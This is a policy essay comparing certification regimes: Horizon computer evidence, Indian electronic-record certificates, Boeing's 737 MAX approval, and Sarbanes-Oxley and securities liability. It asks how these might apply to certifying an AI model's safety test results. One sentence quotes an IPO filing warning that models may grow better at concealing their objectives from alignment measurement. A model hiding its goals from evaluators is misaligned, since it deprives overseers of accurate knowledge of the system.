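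However, the Horizon defendants did receive something much like a section 69 certificate. Its wording was close to the statute's and its signer, Dunks, claimed a responsible position, but it was worthless. After *Shephard*, a court might well have accepted it, since Dunks was familiar with the system and did not need to be an expert. The presumption that a computer was working properly also doesn't explain every conviction. The defence had computer experts in both Misra's case and Hosi's, so their lawyers were already contesting whether Horizon worked, but they lacked Fujitsu's records of what had gone wrong.

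Section 69 was also in force during some of the earlier Post Office prosecutions. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters as an MP, told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. According to Hansard, the letter overturning her conviction arrived in February 2026. His account does not show what part computer evidence played at her trial, so it is only a weak reason to doubt the section.

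The old section would probably have helped a defendant whose lawyer insisted on questioning the signer and whose judge took the answers seriously. In most cases, paragraph Q would have satisfied the section. A stronger rule would require the signer to state what they had checked, who had told them the rest, and which known faults they had considered. To complete such a statement, Dunks would have had to name the engineers, and the court would have been told about the known errors.

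### The English reform debate

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked whether the presumption was fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what could be learned from places where someone must certify that software is reliable. The Ministry was wary of reviving section 69 unchanged, because courts now see computer evidence in huge numbers of cases, including driving offences, and the section could today cover every text message and email.

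It therefore proposed that any reform should apply to evidence that software generates, expressly including AI and algorithms, and not to evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover evidence from accounting systems such as Horizon and automated fraud detectors, but not text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings or reports of the contents of mobile phones. This boundary is convenient for the courts but not very convincing, because a breathalyser calculates its result and the software that extracts data from a phone has to interpret what it finds.

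In February 2026, peers tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to change the law sooner. Chakrabarti's Amendment 61 would have reinstated section 69 outright. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a page by the law reform charity, supports the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon and says that AI and deepfakes have made it more important. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 11 February and asked the government to return with a proposal at the bill's next stage. She said that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had hinted at a possible solution, partly because Levitt was concerned about cases that depend on computer evidence alone.

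In September 2026 the Ministry's page was still headed "Closed call for evidence", with a summary of the responses promised "in due course". The government has moved faster on a related problem. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), published in July, responds to two reviews of how prosecutors give the defence material that might help it. One review recommended an "Intensive Disclosure Regime" for the most complex cases. Earlier access to Fujitsu's error logs might have helped someone in Misra's position more than another signature would have.

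### India's certificate and its second signature

India added section 65B to its Evidence Act of 1872 through the Information Technology Act 2000. The drafters borrowed heavily from England's Civil Evidence Act 1968, whose computer provisions England had already repealed. Section 65B let a party offer a copy of an electronic record without bringing the original device to court if the record met certain conditions. Roughly, people had to have used the computer regularly and entered this kind of information in the ordinary course of their activities. The computer also had to have been working properly, or with faults that did not affect the record.

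Section 65B(4) provided for a certificate that identified the record, described how it was produced, gave details of the device and dealt with those conditions. The signer had to hold a responsible official position in relation to the device or the activities it was used for. As in England, the signer only had to certify to the best of their knowledge and belief.

India's Supreme Court took years to decide how strictly to apply the certificate requirement. In 2005 it allowed other ways of proving electronic records. In *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014) it held that the certificate was compulsory, and in *Shafhi Mohammad v. State of Himachal Pradesh* (2018) it excused parties who did not control the device. It settled the question in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020). In that case, the losing side in a state election claimed that the winner had filed his nomination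 papers late, and relied on video recordings from the election office. Officials supplied copies of the recordings but refused repeated requests for a certificate. The High Court accepted an official's oral evidence instead.

The Supreme Court held that oral evidence could not replace the certificate. A party needs no certificate if it produces the original device, such as a phone or laptop, and the owner testifies about it. If someone else has the device and refuses to certify, the party can ask the judge to order a certificate. The Court excused the challengers from providing a certificate because they had done everything they could to get one. It also read "knowledge and belief" as "knowledge or belief". A signer can therefore certify something they believe but do not know, which is roughly the position Dunks claimed to be in.

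The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, which replaced the Evidence Act on 1 July 2024, keeps the certificate in section 63(4) and supplies a standard form in two parts:

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The person in charge of the device or of the relevant activities | An expert |
| Source of the record | Type of device, make, model and serial number | The same particulars |
| Working order | The device worked properly, or its faults did not affect the record | No statement required |
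| Hash value | The value and the algorithm used | The value and the algorithm used |

The second signature makes it harder to alter a file unnoticed once the expert has calculated its hash. The expert may also notice that the record came from a different device or was copied badly. But the expert does not have to state on the form whether the program that created the record worked correctly. Only the person in charge states that, in much the same terms as paragraph Q. A Horizon printout with an Indian certificate would have had two signatures and a matching hash, but could still have shown a false shortfall.

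Most of the problems Indian courts have reported concern the old certificate. Sometimes the person who controls the device will not sign, as in *Arjun Panditrao*. In other cases investigators fail to get a signature, and the court loses evidence that may have been good. In *Chandrabhan Sudam Sanap v. State of Maharashtra* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to consider security camera footage from a Mumbai railway station because the prosecution had no certificate for it. The Court found the other evidence insufficient and acquitted a man whom the lower courts had sentenced to death for murder.

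The new form will not solve either problem, since a party must now find two signers instead of one. It must also submit a certificate each time it offers the record as evidence. Section 63 does not define "expert". Another section treats the government's official examiners of electronic evidence as experts, but leaves open whether a private specialist or a police technician may sign Part B. If courts insist on official examiners, ordinary litigants may wait a long time for a signature. If they accept almost anyone who can run a hashing program, the second signature will be easy to get but will add little beyond a check that the file has not changed.

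## Boeing's 737 MAX and knowledge divided among teams

In the Horizon cases, the people who signed statements about the computer system often knew little about its faults. Boeing had a similar problem while developing the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Its engineers gave a piece of flight-control software much more power over the aircraft, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not hear about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee with a crime, and a jury acquitted him.

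### How an airliner gets its certificate

Before an airline can fly a new model of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended certificate, and must then show only that the changed parts and whatever they affect meet the rules. Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the MAX, the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

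Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate, and the FAA authorised Boeing's own engineers to decide whether parts of the design complied. Boeing paid these engineers, but they were supposed to act for the FAA. Each of their findings worked much like a supporting certificate, on which the FAA relied when it issued its own. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsh, but it quotes extensively from Boeing's internal emails.

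Most countries' aviation regulators delegate work in this way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that even extensive delegation does not make aircraft unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved. The team found that the FAA was not involved enough on the MAX. The office that supervised Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and there were signs that Boeing's authorised engineers had worked under undue pressure.

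A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, assesses how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another. Boeing was determined that pilots of the previous 737 should need no time in a flight simulator. It wanted the FAA to accept a lower level of training, which a computer course could provide.

### The change to MCAS

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted further forward and higher on the wings. At steep angles, they tended to push the nose up further. In one FAA-required test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed, in conditions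 airline pilots seldom meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

An internal Boeing email of June 2013 warned that if employees emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. One of the authorised engineers agreed to the plan. Boeing told the House Committee that it had repeatedly referred to MCAS by name to regulators and had called it new, and the committee accepted that some documents did so.

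Early in 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old limit. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

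The heads of the MAX programme approved the new MCAS design on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that day, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask if Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing justified the request by saying that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the old version fairly well. The FAA official did not know about the new version and agreed to the request.

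| Who | What they knew about the new version before certification |
|---|---|
| Boeing's stability and control engineers | They proposed it in March 2016 |
| Boeing's programme leaders | They approved it, but the chief project engineer did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA | The engineer had asked about sensor failures in 2015, and raised repeated activation after a test flight in June 2016, but did not tell the FAA |
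| Forkner | The committee could not establish whether he knew on 30 March 2016 |
| FAA staff on certification flights | Boeing says that they saw the new version in operation |
| FAA engineers who reviewed documents | Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the new version |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | It did not know on 30 March 2016 and never had the full picture when it assessed training |

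Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not react in time. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it revised several times, but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. In June 2016 an adviser to the authorised engineers asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but in both crashes it kept operating on faulty data.

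The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016 and of the second in January 2017, and certified the aircraft on 8 March.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but that Boeing had given it the information in fragments, to groups that were not in touch with each other. With the full details, the FAA would probably have demanded a special paper on MCAS, which the review team thought would have exposed the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA produced 88 such papers on other features of the MAX. After the first crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the agency's rules.

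Some of this was deliberate. The Boeing employees who planned in 2013 to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim wanted to avoid extra scrutiny, and they largely succeeded. But MCAS was part of the Speed Trim system, so the description was technically accurate and would have been a poor basis for a charge of lying.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

In October 2021 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas, in *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, announced charges that Forkner had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group and schemed to defraud Boeing's American airline customers of tens of millions of dollars. FlightGlobal reported that the judge dismissed two of the six counts in February 2022, leaving four counts of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication).

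The prosecution alleged that Forkner found out about the new version in November 2016 and then hid it, so it did not need to prove that he knew when he sent his email in March 2016. In November, after MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator, he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document.

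His lawyers said the message described a simulator that was not working properly. According to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, they argued at the trial that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and that Boeing and the FAA were making him a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him on all four counts. Flying reported that one juror put the problem down more to poor communication by the company and its regulator.

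Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing over the MAX, and Forkner's acquittal means only that they failed to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. But it is hard to see whom else they could have convicted of knowingly making a false statement about the change to MCAS. The engineers who designed the change did not ask the FAA to cut MCAS from the manual, and the chief project engineer did not understand important parts of what he had approved. Prosecutors are in a stronger position when the law requires a particular person to sign, as when chief executives must certify their companies' accounts, but they usually still have to prove what that person knew.

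### The case against the company

Boeing itself had already admitted responsibility. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day the two sides filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the department would drop the charge if Boeing met certain terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. According to JD Supra (2021), this comprised $1.77 billion (about 70%) for the airlines that had bought the aircraft, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million (less than 10%).

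The U.S. Department of Justice decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken its agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

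O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. On 31 March, the court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused to rehear the case in May.

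Boeing therefore paid a great deal of money over statements for which no individual was convicted, partly because American law generally holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work if they mean to benefit the company. But the charge against Boeing depended on what two employees knew and intended, and it never went before a jury. According to Fortune, the Justice Department defended the 2025 deal partly by arguing that a jury might have spared Boeing further punishment.

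Families can also sue for compensation without having to prove that anyone lied. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that in August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the second crash.

### A duty to report changes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, now requires the FAA to approve manufacturers' authorised engineers individually. It prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with those engineers' work, for example by threatening them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail, and report later changes that materially affect these disclosures.

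The last of these requirements seems the most useful for a case like MCAS. If Boeing had been required to report the new version to everyone at the FAA who was relying on a description of the old one, the official who received Forkner's email would have had good reason to refuse his request. Another signature at the end would probably have achieved less, since the chief project engineer approved the new design without knowing about the single sensor. Having to sign might have made him ask more questions, but he would still have needed to know which ones to ask.

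A duty to report works badly if engineers have to report only the changes they consider important. When a Boeing engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague wrote "I don't think this is safety", and then described almost exactly what later happened in the crashes. A rule that covers every increase in a system's power or range of operation would depend less on such judgements. The Act's fines for failing to disclose also apply only to knowing violations, so enforcing them still requires proving who knew what.

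Information also doesn't help if managers ignore it. FAA specialists knew that fragments from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, and at least 18 FAA officials recommended against accepting the design. According to the House Committee, FAA management overruled them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA could compare the MAX with detailed written standards and refuse to certify it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists three things that aerospace audits normally have and AI systems mostly lack: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a set standard, and tests of the whole system for faults that arise at that level. The paper also cites a study in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system. No standard settles whether Assistant A's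 1.2% is low enough, and no American agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its developer sells it.

AI products also change much faster. The FAA had almost a year to find out about the redesign of MCAS before it issued the certificate, whereas Anthropic added and removed its faulty instruction to Claude Code within four days. If an outside body had to examine every such change first, a developer could hardly update its products. But software can log changes to a model's instructions automatically, and re-running a test overnight is much cheaper than more test flights. An AI developer would therefore have less excuse than Boeing for leaving its evaluators with a description of the old version.

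## Certificates in finance: executives, auditors and rating agencies

To convict Mark Forkner, prosecutors had to prove what he knew about work that other teams at Boeing had done. Company accounts pose the same difficulty. Hundreds of people contribute to a large company's figures, and when the figures are false, executives can say that nobody told them. In July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which names the chief executive and the chief financial officer in advance as the signers. An older law, the Securities Act of 1933, divides responsibility for the documents companies publish when they sell shares. Several leading AI developers are now subject to both laws.

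### What the executives sign

Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to each quarterly and annual report that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, both executives must certify that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission;
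- to their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that other employees pass material information up to them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in them;
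- they have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The words "to their knowledge" let signers plead ignorance, as did the Horizon statements, in which Andy Dunks of Fujitsu certified a system he barely understood. The item on controls weakens this defence, because an executive who claims that nobody told her about a problem has also certified that she set up a system for being told.

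"Fairly present" also requires more than following accounting rules. *Audit Committee Guide* (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, explains that the SEC meant the phrase to include whatever else investors need for a materially complete picture. An AI developer could likewise run test T exactly as described and still mislead readers by leaving out a harder test on which the model did badly.

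Section 906 requires a second certificate, in which the executives state that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. This certificate omits the phrase "to their knowledge". The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets penalties of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short, and up to $5 million and twenty years for one who does so "willfully". Both offences require knowledge, so an executive who carelessly signs a false report commits neither.

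Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is much milder, but it applies even to executives who knew nothing of the misconduct. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares that they received in the twelve months after it first published the false figures. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the misconduct need not be their own. Liability is therefore strict, but limited to money the executives gained while investors were relying on the wrong accounts.

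### Supporting certificates from lower managers

Sarbanes-Oxley does not require anyone below these two executives to sign, but many companies collect supporting certificates, or sub-certifications, from division and department heads. Lipton and colleagues recommend fitting each certificate to its signer's responsibilities. A manager confirms that the report contains no material misstatement within her area, and that she knows of no weakness in the procedures for getting information into the report.

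They also advise companies to set up a way of resolving reasonable disagreements with the managers asked to sign, and to document the outcome. An AI developer could easily do the same. Suppose the head of Assistant A's deployment team refuses to certify that customers get the tested version, because her team has started serving a compressed copy. The company might re-run the test, change the claim or overrule her. If it keeps a record, the chief executive cannot later claim that nobody raised the issue.

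Supporting certificates can also protect the people who collect them. A chief executive who holds signed assurances can argue that he honestly believed the accounts, and under section 906 honest belief is enough to avoid conviction.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Scrushy founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, and was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges* reported that fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty and that five former finance chiefs testified against him. Scrushy blamed the fraud on his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count.

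The verdict was a poor test of the new certificate. The Los Angeles Times (2005) quoted legal analysts who noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley charge was only one of the 36 and not central to the case. Some thought it would have been surprising for a jury to convict Scrushy on that charge after acquitting him of fraud and conspiracy. That seems right, because the charges depended on whether he knew the accounts were false. His signature proved only that he had vouched for them, which nobody disputed.

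Claiming ignorance does not always work. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former head of WorldCom, who also said he had not known about the fraud at his company. At HealthSouth, Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, had pleaded guilty to the new crime of falsely certifying accounts. People who work closely with the figures are at greater risk under Section 906 than a chief executive who leaves little in writing.

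Scrushy did worse in civil cases, where the other side only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. He settled the SEC's claims for $81 million in 2007, and a court found him liable for $2.88 billion in 2009 (JURIST, *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion*, 2009), though his lawyers said he did not have the money.

Supporting certificates would probably not have exposed this fraud, because some of them would have come from the finance chiefs who took part in it. They are more useful against failures like the one at Boeing, where people had different pieces of information and did not combine them.

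### Evidence on personal signatures

Researchers have tried to measure whether investors learn anything from executives' signatures. On 27 June 2002, a month before Congress passed the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. If investors learned something from an oath, the company's shares should have moved more than the market on the day the oath was filed.

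The results conflict. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that the shares of companies that certified rose abnormally. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for those shares also narrowed, a sign that dealers were less worried about trading with better-informed people. Hirtle (2006) found gains for large bank holding companies, whose accounts are especially hard for outsiders to judge. But *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found essentially no market reaction, whether or not a company certified.

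Because so many companies filed within a few days of each other, the effect of the oaths is hard to separate from that of other news that week. In any case, investors can learn little from a signature that nearly every company supplies unless dishonest executives refuse to give it, but Scrushy swore to HealthSouth's accounts on 14 August.

Studies of auditors examine a different effect, whether people work more carefully when their names are public. An audit firm checks a company's accounts, but one partner leads the work. Britain's Companies Act 2006 required that partner to sign the audit report in their own name for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. The Act expressly provided that this did not add to the partner's civil liability, so any improvement in audit quality should have come from being named.

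Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after the requirement took effect. They found fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. Abnormal accruals (adjustments to profit that a company's business does not explain) shrank, and fewer companies just reached an earnings target. Auditors recorded reservations about the accounts in more of their reports, and investors responded more strongly to reported earnings. Audit fees also rose, which suggests partners either did more work or charged for the additional risk to their reputations.

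These results are encouraging, but the first signed reports appeared in 2009, during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no improvement in audit quality in the Netherlands, which had introduced a similar requirement a few years earlier.

The United States introduced a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017 audit firms have had to name the lead partner in a form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner does not personally sign the audit report. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that naming partners changed the quality or price of audits in the first year. It used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in audits at companies affected by the rule and subtracts the change over the same period at companies it did not affect. This removes trends common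 to both groups, such as the effects of a financial crisis.

The American study has the better comparison, but it tested only disclosure in a form that few investors read. A signature at the foot of the report might have more effect. Together, the studies give weak evidence that printing the evaluation lead's name on Assistant A's certificate would improve the testing, and trying it would take very little effort.

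### How section 11 divides responsibility

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors, with the SEC. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, which makes it harder for defendants to have a case dismissed early, according to *IPO litigation risk* (2026) by the insurance broker HUB International.

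| Who can be liable | For what | What they can plead |
|---|---|---|
| The company issuing the shares | The whole document | No defence of having taken care |
| Executives who sign, directors, and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) | The whole document | For most of it, that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe it. For an expert's part, that they had no good reason to doubt it |
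| Experts named with their written consent, such as auditors | Only the part they prepared or certified | That they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe that part |

The company is therefore strictly liable. The directors, underwriters and experts are liable for something close to negligence, but the burden of proof is reversed, so they have to prove that they were careful.

In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), the court applied these rules to each person in turn. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds in 1961 with a registration statement that overstated its earnings and hid some of its debts. Two of its founders had little education and may never have read the document, but the judge held that this made no difference to their liability. A bank chairman who had joined the board only a month earlier was also liable, because he had relied on his colleagues'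 general assurances. He had a defence for the figures that the auditors had certified, since he had no reason to doubt them.

The auditors were responsible for those figures and not for the rest of the prospectus. The accountant who made the final check before the sale spent about 20 hours on it. He asked the company's managers questions but did not verify their answers, so the auditors also failed to prove that they had been careful.

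Directors and underwriters cannot always rely on an expert either. When WorldCom's investors sued the banks that had sold its bonds, a federal judge ruled in 2004 that underwriters may not ignore warning signs in audited accounts. One possible sign was that WorldCom reported much lower costs, relative to its revenue, than its competitors. By the same logic, a director who saw that Assistant A complied with 1.2% of harmful requests while similar models complied with 10% should ask why.

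Section 11 would fit the certificate for Assistant A fairly well. Suppose the developer's prospectus quoted the 1.2% figure and named an outside evaluator, with its consent, as the source. The evaluator would be responsible for the figure, but not for the claim that customers receive the tested version, unless it had certified that too. The directors could generally rely on the evaluator for the figure, but would have to investigate for themselves whether the product had changed. The developer would be liable for both claims, even if every team had been careful.

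The heads of the data and training teams would not normally be liable, because they neither sign the document nor are named in it as experts. A company that wants to hold them accountable for their work has to do so through supporting certificates and employment contracts.

### The rating agencies refuse to be experts

An expert is liable under section 11 only after consenting to be named, and in 2010 the rating agencies in the United States refused to consent. These agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, publish grades of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. At the time, they faced little risk of liability under section 11, because an SEC rule let companies quote ratings in a registration statement without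 the agencies' consent as experts.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010, repealed that exemption. It also made it easier for investors to sue an agency for fraud, by letting them allege that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating. The agencies immediately announced that they would not consent to being named.

For ordinary corporate bonds this hardly mattered, because companies could leave the ratings out of their registration statements and investors could look them up elsewhere. But issuers of bonds backed by loans, such as car loans, had to disclose ratings in the prospectus if the sale depended on them. Because they could no longer do so without consent, public sales of these bonds stopped. On 22 July, within a day of Congress making the agencies liable as experts, SEC staff gave issuers a way to sell the bonds by telling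 Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against it if it omitted the ratings. This relief was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

American audit firms similarly worried that naming partners in their reports might require the partners' consent and expose them to liability under section 11. The audit regulator put the names in a separate form partly for this reason.

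Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act became law in July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012. After the Act, companies received lower ratings than companies with similar finances had received before it. The agencies also gave more false warnings, which were speculative ("junk") ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Their downgrades moved bond and share prices less, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

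The researchers explain this as self-protection. An agency that rates a failing company too highly is likely to face a lawsuit and a scandal, but few people notice if it rates a sound one too harshly. Agencies therefore have more reason to be harsh when the threat of punishment grows. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition there, and the researchers argue that this gave them more reputation to protect.

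There are good reasons to doubt that the law caused all of this. The agencies had just suffered the worst embarrassment in their history and would probably have become stricter anyway. The study controls for the business cycle and for companies' characteristics, but every American agency came under the Act on the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (DeHaan, 2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though investors seemed to rely on them less. The two studies define good performance differently, and a small market reaction may mean that investors had lost faith in the agencies even as the agencies' work improved.

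The experiment also did not test section 11 liability, because the agencies escaped it. They faced a greater risk of fraud suits and closer regulation, but no court examined whether a particular rating rested on a reasonable investigation. The results are therefore better evidence of how forecasters respond to a general threat of lawsuits and regulation than of what happens when experts have to show that they took reasonable care.

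An AI evaluator could respond in the same way if it faced lawsuits only when it approved a model that later caused harm. It might call almost every model potentially dangerous, and readers would stop paying attention. Liability for the accuracy of a plain test result seems less likely to cause such excessive caution than liability for a verdict that the model is safe. A result such as "12 of 1,000" describes something that has already happened, and anybody with the evaluation record can check it, whereas a rating predicts a rare event.

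### AI developers and false safety claims in filings

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have filed reports with the SEC for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined them when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026 and that its shares would begin trading on Nasdaq the next day. Its executives must sign certificates under sections 302 and 906 with each quarterly and annual report it files after the statement took effect. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June but had "not decided on timing yet", according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI is not exposed to section 11 until a final version takes effect.

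Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81.3 billion. Section 11 caps each buyer's recovery at the offering price, so that sum is roughly the theoretical maximum for the sale. Actual awards depend on how far the falsehood lowers the share price. Suppose a listed developer sold shares at $83 on the basis of a false safety figure, and they were worth $70 when investors sued. If the company proved that a general decline in technology shares caused half the fall, each buyer could recover $6.50 per share. Buyers of 100 million shares would receive $650 million in total. If the price never fell, they would receive nothing, even if the model was dangerous.

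Companies protect themselves by describing what could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page IPO filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Few companies warn investors that their own product tests may become less reliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

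Warning investors about a risk gives a company little protection if the event has already happened. Investors in AI companies have alleged that the companies described problems as hypothetical after they had occurred, according to DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025). In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim to proceed against Alphabet, which had reported no material changes to its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. Investors in Assistant A's developer could make the same argument if it warned that test items "may" leak into its training data when its data team had already found them there.

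The wording of a safety claim also affects a developer's legal exposure. In a case about Tesla's self-driving technology, a court treated words such as "superhuman" as vague optimism that could not support a lawsuit. The Daily Journal reports that the court thought statements that safety "bears out in the statistics" and references to "objective numbers" on the low risk of injury could support one, although it dismissed the case. Technical claims are also difficult to prove false. Alston & Bird (2025) describe a complaint that alleged a company's cars tended to drive erratically but did not address whether human drivers did the same.

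The law therefore gives developers some reason to avoid exact figures, the most useful part of a safety claim. "Assistant A is remarkably safe" is less risky to publish than "Assistant A complied with 1.2% of the requests in test T."

The law partly protects statements of opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had said it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that wrote "we believe Assistant A is safe" without testing the version on sale would be in a similar position.

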